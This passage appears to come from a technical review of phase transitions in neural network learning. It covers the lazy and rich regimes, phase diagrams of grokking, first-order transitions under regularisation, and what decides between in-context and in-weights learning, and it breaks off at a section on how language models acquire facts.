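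Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five versions of the random walk on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which λ is known exactly. The standard version, which Hoogland and colleagues had used for their language model, was very sensitive to the step size. At step sizes where its average error was near zero, many of its walks diverged. It consistently underestimated λ at the solutions with the most freedom but was accurate at more typical ones, so it could exaggerate the rise in λ as a network moves from the solutions with the most freedom to more typical ones.

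RMSProp-SGLD, a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings and better at ranking solutions correctly. It also gave more consistent curves for attention heads in a four-layer language model. When the step size was too large, it failed visibly, whereas standard SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. There is no proof that even RMSProp-SGLD samples the nearby weights correctly in networks like these.

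## How do learning rate, weight decay, initialisation and width move the boundaries?

Training settings affect which solution a network reaches and whether it learns any features. Four settings often appear on the axes of phase diagrams: the size of the initial weights, the width, the learning rate, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

### Lazy and rich training

A very wide network can fit its training data while its hidden neurons hardly change. If it has 10,000 of them, tiny coordinated changes in each add up to a large change in the output. The neurons keep responding to the random directions they started with, so training amounts to fitting a linear model to random features. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough that the neurons come to respond to properties of the data.

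Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, mapped the border between these regimes for a network with one hidden layer. Their order parameter is the distance the input weights travel during training, divided by their initial length. As the number of hidden neurons m goes to infinity, this ratio goes to zero in the lazy regime (which they call linear) and to infinity in what they call the condensed regime. It stays finite on the critical line between them.

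The axes describe how the initial weights scale with the width m. One axis is the exponent γ in κ ≈ m^(−γ), where κ is the typical contribution of one neuron to the output at the start of training. A larger γ means smaller contributions in a wide network. The other axis is the exponent γ′ in the ratio of the initial output weights to the initial input weights, which is about m^(−γ′).

A rough estimate locates the border when both layers start with weights of similar size (γ′ = 0). If all the neurons pull in the same direction, they can produce an output of about mκ, while the right answers are of order 1. The weights then have to change by roughly these amounts:

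| γ | Change needed with 10,000 neurons | Change needed with 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1% | about 0.1% |
| 1 | about as large as the weights themselves | about as large as the weights themselves |
| 1.75 | growth by a factor of about 32 | growth by a factor of about 180 |

The border is therefore at γ = 1. If the output weights start much smaller than the input weights, they can grow while the input weights barely change, which moves the border to γ = 1 + γ′.

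Luo and colleagues proved that the order parameter behaves this way on both sides of the line when training uses infinitely small steps. On the condensed side, the proof assumes that training reaches a low loss. They also trained networks with 1,000 to 40,000 neurons on four data points, and larger networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. As width increased, the relative change fell on one side of a line close to the predicted one and rose on the other. Zhao's test requires this kind of sharpening with size.

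The two regimes also produce different representations. With γ = 0.5, the network fit a rather jagged curve to the four data points, and its neurons barely changed direction during training. With γ = 1.75, the curve consisted of straight segments, and the active neurons had gathered in a few directions, so many encoded the same feature.

Common initialisation schemes fall in different places on this map. LeCun and He initialisation are in the lazy regime (γ = γ′ = 1/2), while Xavier initialisation is on the critical line (γ = 1, γ′ = 0). But these positions are for a network with a single hidden layer whose width goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed. The map also has no axis for learning rate or weight decay.

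### Signals that appear early, late or briefly

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, put the learning rate on one axis and the spread of the initial weights on the other. Their solvable case is a linear student with a weight matrix W that learns from a teacher matrix W*, which contains a single pattern. With unlimited data and learning rate η, one training step gives

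W′ = (1 − η)W + ηW*

Each step shrinks the random starting weights and adds some of the teacher's pattern. The pattern becomes visible when one eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix separates from the noise, in a BBP transition. For η below 1, this happens once

(1 − η)ᵗ < 1/(1 + cσ)

where t is the number of steps, σ sets the spread of the initial weights, and c is the fourth root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. With half as many outputs as inputs, c is 0.84, and the signal first appears at these steps:

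| Initial spread σ | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | step 35 | step 4 | step 1 |
| 1 | step 61 | step 6 | step 1 |
| 4 | step 147 | step 14 | step 3 |

Park and colleagues draw their main boundary by whether the signal is visible after one step. For σ = 1, that requires a learning rate above 0.46. Training overshoots at learning rates above 1 and diverges above 2. A signal can then appear only briefly. With σ = 2 and a learning rate of 2.4, for example, the formulas give a signal that is visible after the first step, vanishes at the second and never returns. Scarce data narrows the range of learning rates at which the signal appears after one step.

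In this linear model, every run with a learning rate below 1 eventually learns the pattern. The boundary at 0.46 therefore separates fast from slow learning, and the final representation is the same on both sides.

Park and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate age from photographs of faces. After 300 passes through the data, the test error was low only in a central region of the diagram. To look for a learned signal without knowing the right answer, they compared the main directions in the weights across seeds. In the central region, several directions were similar across seeds and looked like facial features. With a low learning rate and large initial weights, the directions were random. When the learning rate was too high, little more than one direction was similar across seeds. That direction matched the main variation among the photographs and was mostly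 unrelated to age.

The directions may be random only because 300 passes were too few, as with the undertrained networks in Bal's control experiment. For nonlinear networks, the theory mainly covers the first training step and the first layer, and it doesn't cover Adam.

### Grokking and the arrangement of numbers

Learning rate and weight decay are also the axes of the best-known phase diagrams of grokking, or delayed generalisation. The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, 50 + 60 = 13. The network trains on a random half of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums, and the other half forms the validation set. Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported grokking on tasks like this in 2022.

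In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) explained how a network can correctly answer sums it wasn't trained on. Their simplified network learns a vector, or embedding, for each number. It adds the vectors of the two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. Suppose a network trained on ordinary addition has learned that 6 + 8 = 14 and is then given 5 + 9 for the first time. If the vectors for 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those for 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input and outputs 14.

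The four vectors then form a parallelogram. If every possible parallelogram forms, the numbers are evenly spaced along a line. In modular addition they form a circle instead, since counting up eventually leads back to zero. Liu and colleagues use the share of possible parallelograms that have formed as an order parameter, which predicted their networks' accuracy well.

The training examples can force this arrangement. When two sums in the training set have the same answer, a decoder that gives different outputs for different inputs can be right only if the two pairs of vectors add up to the same point, which gives an equation the vectors must satisfy. For the numbers 0 to 3, the equations from 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 are enough to put all four vectors on an evenly spaced line, with only its starting point and spacing left free.

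For the numbers 0 to 9, the calculation gives a threshold at about 40 per cent of the 55 distinct sums, and trained networks showed a transition at about the same point. Just above the threshold, the equations constrain some of the numbers only weakly, so those numbers settle into place slowly. This explains why grokking takes longer as the training set shrinks towards the threshold.

### A race between embeddings and decoder

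A flexible decoder can fit the training examples without organising the embeddings, because it can learn to map two quite different points to 14. Whether the structure forms therefore depends on whether the decoder or the embeddings learn faster.

Liu and colleagues gave the embeddings and the decoder separate learning rates. A fast decoder with slow embeddings memorised the training examples. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalised, but late. Results were best when the embeddings learned moderately faster than the decoder.

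In other diagrams, they fixed the learning rate of the embeddings and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. They sorted each run into one of four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
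| Memorisation | yes | no | not applicable |
| Confusion | no | no | not applicable |

When the decoder learned quickly, weak weight decay led to memorisation and strong weight decay led to confusion. Grokking occurred in a strip between comprehension and memorisation, both for addition and for a permutation task. Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking results from badly tuned settings.

They found the same four phases in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned addition modulo 53, but the positions of the boundaries carried over less well. Moderate weight decay on the decoder sped up generalisation a lot in the transformer, unlike in the simplified network. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut the time to generalise to below 1,000 steps and removed grokking.

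Some boundaries in the phase diagram come from the chosen cut-offs. A network that first generalises at step 100,001 counts as memorising, and the delay between fitting the training data and generalising could change smoothly across the 1,000-step cut-off.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a boundary that doesn't depend on such cut-offs. They considered networks trained with random noise until equilibrium, so the amount of data, the noise and the width replace training time as control parameters. In their first model, a student learns from a teacher whose output has a linear part and a smaller cubic part, both depending on the same single direction in the input.

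The order parameter Φ is the overlap between one student neuron's weights and the teacher's direction. The probability that a neuron has overlap Φ is proportional to exp(−d·s(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs. With little data, s has a single minimum at Φ = 0. As the amount of data grows, minima appear near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 and deepen until they are as low as the one at zero. Some neurons then switch to the teacher's direction, and almost none have intermediate overlaps, which makes the transition first-order.

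The calculation gives three phases:

- Before the transition, every neuron fluctuates around zero overlap. The network adapts slightly to the data, but its state connects smoothly to the lazy limit.
- In a mixed phase, some neurons have aligned with the teacher and the rest have not.
- With still more data, all the neurons have aligned.

Rubin and colleagues compare the mixed phase to droplets in a vapour. When water vapour is compressed, some of it condenses, which relieves the pressure and keeps the rest from condensing at once. Similarly, the first neurons to align reduce the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the other neurons to align.

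Where the transition falls depends on a single combination of settings:

u = N²A/(σ⁴dm)

Here N is the number of examples, m the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise strength, and A a setting for the size of the output weights. The transition comes at u ≈ 30.2 for the cubic part used in the paper. Because N is squared, doubling the data raises u fourfold. Doubling the width halves u if the other settings stay the same, so the wider network needs about 1.4 times as many examples to reach the transition.

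For 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons, the formula predicts a transition at σ² ≈ 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks and found that the student began to learn the cubic part at about that value. The change became sharper as they scaled up the model. They estimate that a lazy network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, rather than 3,000. The rich network needs fewer because it first learns the teacher's direction from the easy linear part, then reuses it for the cubic part.

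As the noise falls, the paper's second model, which learns modular addition, goes through the same three phases. Its error drops by about 30 per cent over the mixed phase.

The theory derives a sudden change in what the neurons represent, which probably underlies grokking. It doesn't cover grokking's delay, because it describes a system at equilibrium, which has no training time. It also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and validation accuracy. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and show in separate experiments that feature learning and a gap can occur together in finite datasets.

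### How the map shifts as data grows

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, disagree that bad tuning is the root cause of grokking. They define a dataset's low-loss region as all the weights whose loss on that dataset is below some threshold. The training and validation sets have different low-loss regions, and a network that generalises is where the two overlap. On their account, a grokking network first enters the training region outside this overlap and later drifts into it.

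The drift is possible because the training loss can keep falling after training accuracy has reached 100 per cent. In their run with modulus 97, the network fitted all the training sums after about 1,000 passes. Its training loss then fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time validation accuracy approached 99 per cent.

Each extra example constrains the weights further, so both regions shrink as the dataset grows. Tian and colleagues argue that the parts outside the overlap shrink until the two regions nearly coincide. After that, no choice of learning rate or weight decay can produce grokking.

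To test this, they trained a small transformer to compute xʸ modulo 1997 for x and y below a limit n, which they raised from 97 to 1997. For each n, they swept a grid of learning rates and weight decays. As n grew, the memorisation cells disappeared and comprehension cells appeared, along with many confusion cells. Grokking did not appear at any n. With a modulus of 997, it appeared at n = 197, 397 and 597, but not at 97 or 797. They suggest that the task with modulus 1997 needs so much data that the regions already coincide by the time the network can learn it.

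This explanation fits the result but was proposed after it. Tian and colleagues also infer how well the regions coincide largely from the number of cells in each phase, which is what they want to explain. As a separate check, they tried to lower the training loss while raising the validation loss. This was easy at n = 97 and failed at n = 1,997, but at the larger size the network could hardly fit the training examples either, so the failure may only mean that training had become harder. Runs on the largest dataset also had fewer weight updates (about 62,000, compared with 150,000 for the smallest), so some of its confusion cells may be unfinished runs.

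Halving a standard transformer's layers, attention heads and width increased the number of comprehension cells on addition modulo 97, while doubling all three made comprehension rare. The direction matches Rubin and colleagues' formula, in which a wider network needs more data.

Researchers produced grokking on MNIST by training on only 1,000 images and multiplying the initial weights by nine, according to Tian and colleagues. Larger initial weights make a network of fixed width lazier, so it can fit the training images before it learns useful features.

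### The same amount of data, split differently

Tian and colleagues' most informative experiment changed only which sums went into the training set. In a random split, 12 + 30 may be in the training set while 30 + 12 is in the validation set. They instead kept each such pair together in one set or the other. The training set still contained half of the 9,409 sums, but validation accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different seeds and splits.

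The number of training examples therefore can't be what determines whether a network groks. Mirror pairs are nearly redundant, so a better measure is coverage, the share of mirror pairs with at least one member in the training set. Coverage is about 75 per cent for a random half of the sums but only 50 per cent when the pairs stay together. Tian and colleagues approached the threshold in two ways and found similar coverage each time:

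| What they varied | No complete grokking | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a random training set | 40% of sums (coverage 0.64) | 45% of sums (coverage 0.70) |
| Share of mirror pairs kept together | 70% of pairs (coverage 0.65) | 60% of pairs (coverage 0.68) |

This matters for the best-known rival account, by Varma and colleagues (2023). Rubin and colleagues summarise its main idea as follows: the generalising solution is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Memorising becomes less efficient with every added example, while a general rule stays as efficient however many examples it covers. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and a network should grok only above it.

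The mirror-pair experiment rules out a critical dataset size measured in raw examples, but there could still be one measured in distinct facts. The result is also compatible with the theory of Liu and colleagues, which already treats 12 + 30 and 30 + 12 as the same example. Their threshold of 40 per cent was for ten numbers and ordinary addition, so there is no reason to expect the same figure here. Because both explanations remain possible, the experiment doesn't show that misaligned low-loss regions are the cause.

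The accounts differ more clearly on what moves a network from memorising to generalising. Varma and colleagues attribute the change to the advantage of the more efficient solution. Weight decay normally provides this advantage by penalising large weights. But Tian and colleagues' standard run grokked with weight decay set to zero, so explicit weight decay can't be necessary, though training may still favour efficient solutions in some other way.

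A better test of the geometric account is to take a network that has already generalised and continue training it on fewer examples. Removing examples only loosens the constraints, so the network should still be in the overlap, and the geometry alone does not predict that it will leave. If efficiency matters, the network should go back to memorising once the dataset is below the critical size. Varma and colleagues reported this reversal and called it "ungrokking". Tian and colleagues could attribute it to the path that training takes, but then a factor they treat as secondary would have to explain most of the reversal.

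Liu et al. and Tian et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Better settings can remove grokking when the dataset is fixed, but grokking may not occur in the first place if there is enough data for the size of the network.

### Turning up regularisation on an image classifier

Strong weight decay eventually stops a network from fitting even its training data. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, found that this happens in several jumps. They used L2 regularisation, a close relative of weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss:

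loss = error + β × (squared length of the weight vector)

They trained small networks with two hidden layers on MNIST without a penalty, then raised the penalty strength β in small steps, retraining each network from its previous weights. The error rose smoothly for a while and then jumped, with five large jumps and some smaller ones. At each large jump, the network lost the ability to recognise one or more digits. Three networks with different starting weights gave indistinguishable curves, and a tenfold higher learning rate left the jumps in place.

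The jumps are first-order transitions, with β as the control parameter. As β rises, a solution with a shorter weight vector eventually has a lower penalised loss than a more accurate one. The error surface between the two solutions curves downwards in some directions, which creates a barrier in the penalised loss, so the network can't move gradually from one to the other. Ersoy and colleagues measured the curvature near the fourth transition and found that it turned negative in at least one direction.

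Because of the barrier, a network can stay in the old solution for a while after a better one exists, just as very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C. Ersoy and colleagues note that the jump typically comes at a higher β than the point where the two losses cross, and that the gap depends on the training method. Lowering β again after the jump would show how large this lag is.

The network loses digits somewhat as the toy models lose features, with the least valuable going first. But a digit class is a much coarser unit than a feature, and losing a class doesn't show which internal directions have disappeared. Ersoy and colleagues studied only fully connected networks on MNIST, and they leave open how the path traced by raising β relates to an ordinary training run. So the order in which a network loses digits may not be the reverse of the order in which it learned them.

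## How does the variety of training data decide between memorising and inferring?

In the grokking experiments, every training example followed the same rule, such as addition modulo 97. Text on the web follows many rules, and a prompt may follow one that was absent from a language model's training data. The model can often still infer the rule from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The alternative is in-weights learning, where the model relies on tasks stored in its weights during training. Which of the two a network learns depends largely on data diversity, the number K of distinct tasks in its training data.

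### What a network gains by memorising

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares the two strategies on three tasks. The simplest task uses urns of coloured balls. A transformer sees a series of balls drawn from one urn, each put back after the draw, and has to predict the next colour. All its training sequences come from the same K urns.

Suppose a network is trained on two urns of red and blue balls, one 90 per cent red and the other 20 per cent red. A memorising network stores both proportions and uses the balls drawn so far to estimate which urn they came from. An inferring network uses only the counts of the balls drawn. If r of the first n balls are red, it gives the next ball a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of being red.

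| Balls seen so far | True share of red | Memorising prediction | Inferring prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red and 1 blue, from the first urn | 90% | 84% | 67% |
| 600 red and 400 blue, from a new urn | 60% | 90% | 60% |

The memorising network does better on the training urns, especially after only a few balls, but it stays wrong about a new urn no matter how many balls are drawn. Training rewards only performance on the training urns, so it is puzzling that a network would ever learn to infer.

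### The first evidence that diversity matters

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. A large number of character classes favoured in-context learning, as did burstiness, meaning that the same class turned up several times within a sequence. As Wurgaft and colleagues describe, researchers test for in-weights learning by leaving the test character out of the context, so that there is no label to copy.

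In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks, K. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights, and the transformer was given up to 16 inputs with noisy answers computed from those weights. They compared its predictions with those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor averages the K training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The inferring predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that gives the best possible predictions here if a task can have any weights drawn from a bell curve.

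With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor, then moved gradually towards ridge regression as the number of tasks, K, grew. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept K fixed and added training sequences. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra training brought the predictions closer to the memorising predictor's when K was below the threshold, and closer to ridge regression's when K was above it. A smaller transformer had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while extra layers or width raised it.

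Above the threshold, the transformer generalised because it did not minimise its training loss. It solved new tasks almost as well as possible, but its loss on the training tasks was higher than the memorising predictor's.

### Four phases in a two-layer transformer

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced a task that shows more of this process and presented the task's first phase diagram. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explained what the network computes in each phase and why the boundaries fall where they do.

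Gibson and colleagues trained a transformer to predict each next state in sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and was defined by a table of 100 transition probabilities. They drew K such tables at random, kept them fixed, and generated each training sequence from one of them. The transformer had two layers, each with an attention block followed by a small feedforward network.

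A network can use one-point statistics, which are the frequencies of the states so far, or two-point statistics, which record how often each state followed each other state. Suppose 10 of the first 100 states are state 4. The one-point estimate of the probability that state 4 comes next is (10 + 1)/(100 + 10), or 10 per cent. But if the current state is 3, and 4 followed 8 of the 10 earlier 3s, the two-point estimate is (8 + 1)/(10 + 10), or 45 per cent.

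Either kind of statistic can serve for inferring or for recognising a stored chain, which makes four strategies:

| Phase | Statistics | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | one-point | frequencies in the sequence |
| M₁ | one-point | stored table of the chain it recognises |
| M₂ | two-point | stored table of the chain it recognises |
| G₂ | two-point | transition frequencies in the sequence |

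Each strategy has an exact ideal predictor. Gibson and colleagues measured how far the transformer's probabilities were from each predictor's, on both training chains and new ones. At almost every combination of K and training time, the transformer closely matched one of the four predictors, and its loss plateaued near the predictors' losses. The match is ambiguous early in training when K is large, because G₁ and M₁ then both give nearly equal probabilities to all the states.

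Every network began in G₁. Networks trained on few chains moved to M₁ and then gradually to M₂, while those trained on many chains jumped to G₂. Networks trained on an intermediate number jumped to G₂ but later drifted into M₂, losing their ability to predict new chains while their training loss continued to fall. Singh and colleagues had reported this effect, called transient generalisation, in 2023.

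One axis of this map is training time, so some of its borders mark changes within a run rather than strict phase boundaries. The phases also mix. Park and colleagues reproduced their network's predictions almost perfectly with a weighted average of four similar strategies. They derived the weights from training chains only, yet the weights also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

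### Attention patterns as order parameters

Gibson and colleagues also looked for the phases inside the network. One order parameter is the average share of first-layer attention that goes to the preceding state. It is close to zero when attention is spread over the whole sequence and 1 when all of it goes to the preceding state. Another is the share of second-layer attention that goes to states immediately following earlier occurrences of the current state, a pattern characteristic of an induction head. They also measured how many positions each layer effectively attends to.

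First-layer attention to the preceding state rose sharply on entering either two-point phase, G₂ or M₂. Second-layer attention was focused in G₂ but spread over the sequence in M₂, which distinguished the two phases. The first layer attends broadly in both G₁ and M₁, and these measurements don't separate them, so locating the border between them depends on comparing predictions.

Attention patterns can show changes in a network that are hard to see in its accuracy. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to infer from examples which of three labelling schemes was in use. With one attention head per layer, accuracy plateaued at 30–40 per cent, about 75 per cent and 100 per cent, with a new attention pattern at each plateau. With several heads, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly.

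### Two circuits for two-point statistics

To find which parts of the network mattered, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

In G₂, the network contains an induction head that averages over matches instead of copying a single one. The first attention layer writes each state's predecessor next to it. If the current state is 3, the second layer finds every position whose predecessor is 3 and averages the states at those positions, which gives the two-point estimate.

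In the M₂ circuit, the first layer turns each neighbouring pair of states into a code. The second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence into a single list of numbers, called a task vector. The last feedforward network combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the stored transition probabilities. The first feedforward network is needed to make the pair codes nonlinear. If each pair code were the sum of a code for each state, the average would depend only on how common each state is.

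Gibson and colleagues tested this account by transplanting task vectors. They gave a network trained on 128 chains a sequence from one chain, but inserted the task vector from another. The network kept track of the current state in the sequence it was reading and predicted the next state from the other chain's table.

A simplified version of the M₂ circuit learned to infer new chains, as well as memorise old ones, when it had enough training chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers, which is large enough to hold a whole transition table. Finding a task vector in a network therefore doesn't alone show whether the network has memorised its tasks.

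### K₁*: the circuit that forms first wins

The first boundary, K₁*, is at about 94 chains. Networks trained on fewer chains never form an induction head, while those trained on more do, at least for a while. Gibson and colleagues argue that the boundary exists because a network forms an induction head only if it can do so before it memorises the chains. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with each chain added.

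A race produces a sharp boundary if the leader holds back its rival. Gibson and colleagues model the network's output as a mixture of the two circuits' predictions:

prediction = θ × (circuit a) + (1 − θ) × (circuit b)

Training raises θ when circuit a gives the right answer more probability than circuit b. The gradient that improves circuit b is proportional to 1 − θ, so b learns more slowly as θ rises. A small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have been better.

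The evidence for a race is strong. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, differing only in their seeds, on 94 chains. Each network either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps. In another experiment, the researchers made the first layer learn to attend to the preceding state ten times more slowly, without changing what the network could compute. This roughly doubled K₁*. The losses of the possible solutions were unchanged, so comparing them can't explain the shift. Telling the network which chain each sequence came from, which speeds up memorising, raised K₁* about tenfold.

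The induction head forms suddenly because neither half helps much without the other. Near the G₁ plateau, most of the possible gain depends on the product of the two halves' strengths, which is tiny when both are small. Two weak regularities in the data start the process. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier, which favours attention to the preceding state. When Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity in a simplified transformer, that attention grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as they had calculated. They also derived how the delay grows with sequence length, but the formula failed for networks with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent positions. Their main transformer also uses this encoding.

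The race explanation is also consistent with an earlier result from Park and colleagues. A transformer four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before G₂ appeared, which they attribute to faster memorising in the larger network. With two-state chains, which are easy to memorise, G₂ hardly ever appeared, even with 2,048 chains. They note that Kirsch and colleagues found the opposite effect of width in a different setting, so the effect may depend on the setting.

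### K₂*: how many chains the network can store

Between K₁* and a second boundary, K₂*, generalisation is temporary. Gibson and colleagues measured how long it lasted, from the sudden drop in loss at the start of G₂ until the training loss fell below that of the ideal G₂ predictor, which is impossible without memorising. The duration followed a power law:

duration ∝ (K₂* − K)^(−γ), with γ ≈ 2 and K₂* ≈ 7,000

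The duration roughly quadruples each time the remaining distance to K₂* halves, so it would be 16 times as long at 6,125 chains as at 3,500. Above K₂*, the network should never memorise.

A second estimate comes from counting memorised chains, those that the network predicted better than the ideal G₂ predictor could. Beyond about 256 chains, the network could memorise only some of them. The memorised share shrank as the number of chains grew, and a straight line through it reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

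Both estimates are extrapolations. A network that memorises extremely slowly looks the same as one that never memorises, and the power-law fit has to determine the threshold and the exponent together. The two methods give similar values, which makes such a limit plausible, but 7,000 is only a rough figure.

The M₂ strategy should have a limit because the transformer's memory is finite. With unlimited memory, M₂ would have the lower training loss at any K. But 7,000 chains have 630,000 free transition probabilities and the transformer has only about 90,000 weights, so at best it could store them roughly. In a simplified version of the M₂ circuit, the threshold grew almost exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100 numbers. Removing one hidden layer from the network that decodes the task vector cut the threshold tenfold, whereas adding a layer to the network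 that encodes the pairs made little difference.

K₂* is a phase boundary in the strict sense, because the best solution available to a particular network changes there. But K₁* depends on the path that training takes, so a different optimiser could move it without changing the best solution.

### Is generalisation above the threshold permanent?

Raventós and colleagues suggested that a transformer above their threshold would keep getting closer to ridge regression. They trained their smaller transformer for up to two million steps. With up to about 1,000 tasks, it came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away. With more tasks, it was still getting closer when training ended.

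Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer generalised throughout 100,000 steps. It got closer to ridge regression but approached the memorising predictor even faster. They infer that it would probably have started memorising eventually. They would have missed this drift if they had measured only the distance from ridge regression.

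This falls short of the refutation they claim, because they did not see the regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks turn to memorising. Those numbers are also far below 2,900, where Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold for their small transformer, although the set-ups differ, including in how noisy the answers are.

Their theory gives a better reason to expect a late switch. It treats training as a gradual change in the odds between the two strategies:

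log odds of memorising = c·N^(1−a)·ΔL − B

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is, and B is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants a and c come from fitting the formula to trained networks. This resembles the trade-off between loss and complexity in singular learning theory, except that the evidence builds up more slowly than N. The switch comes when the log odds reach zero:

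N* = [B/(c·ΔL)]^(1/(1−a))

With a = 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty makes the switch come four times later. More tasks raise B and make the two strategies' predictions more alike, which lowers ΔL, so N* grows faster than K. With only three fitted constants in each setting, the theory closely matched how networks moved between the two strategies on all three tasks. However, the complexity estimates came from the compressed size of a program for each strategy, and in three cases one of these sizes had to be multiplied by five to get a good fit.

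Even under this theory, generalisation can be permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that N* goes to infinity if the two strategies become so alike that ΔL is practically zero. The two-boundary picture of Gibson and colleagues also allows both results, with generalisation temporary below K₂* and permanent above it. But K₂* depends on what the network can store, so a number of tasks that makes generalisation permanent in a small network may not be enough in a larger one.

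### A transition that can be solved exactly

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a transition from memorising to in-context learning for the same kind of regression task. They removed the nonlinear parts of a transformer, leaving a single attention layer. For a context of ℓ inputs xᵢ with answers yᵢ, the prediction for a new input x is essentially

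ŷ = x · Γ(average of yᵢxᵢ)

where Γ is a matrix that the network learns. The average is a noisy estimate of the hidden task weights, up to a constant, and Γ corrects it. Finding the best Γ is itself a ridge regression, so Lu and colleagues could calculate the error exactly in the limit of many input dimensions d. In that limit, K and ℓ grow in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences grows as d². A problem with twice as many dimensions therefore needs twice as many tasks and four times as many sequences. Their experiments with full transformers were consistent with this scaling.

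Memorising is milder in this model than in the Markov-chain networks, because a single matrix can favour the directions that the training tasks occupy but can't look up individual tasks. When there are fewer training tasks than dimensions, some directions contain only noise during training. Γ learns to suppress those directions, so the network misses any part of a new task that lies in them. A deep transformer can recognise individual tasks, which may be why the one in Raventós and colleagues' main experiment needed between 2,000 and 4,000 tasks per dimension.

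More training tasks don't always help. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the calculation to training and test tasks that vary in different directions. When the test tasks lay along directions in which the training tasks varied little, the error could rise as K increased, probably because the network learned more precisely which directions it could ignore.

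### Generalising beyond the range of the training tasks

In most of these experiments, new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, also varied how widely the training tasks were spread. Each task was a direction in ten dimensions, and the training tasks all lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction. At φ = 180°, they covered the whole sphere.

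With φ below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the training range but worse on tasks outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well on both. Noise in the answers moved this transition to about 135°. An ideal predictor that knew the training range would never output a task outside it, so here too the network generalises by departing from the best solution for its training data.

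Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers on a grid of angles and numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. They used a loss of 0.01 as the cut-off between good and poor performance, which gave three phases:

| Phase | New tasks inside the training range | New tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|
| In-weights learning | poor | poor |
| Generalising within the range | good | poor |
| Generalising beyond the range | good | good |

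The phase boundaries run diagonally across the grid, so the number of tasks needed to move a network from one phase to another depends on how varied those tasks are.

Generalising from a 120° range is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies close to 90° from any given direction. Directions within 120° make up about 94 per cent of the surface, and those within 135° make up over 99 per cent. The transformers became equally good everywhere only when the training range covered all but a small part of the sphere. Partial generalisation, however, began at about 45°, where the training range covers less than 1 per cent of the surface.

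## How common must a fact be before a language model learns it?

A language model can't work out where a particular person was born from a general rule, so it has to memorise that fact or guess. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model can fail to memorise such facts even after seeing them thousands of times if the source containing them makes up too small a share of its training data. Their control parameters are the size of the model and that share, which they call the mixing ratio r.

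### Invented people in real web text

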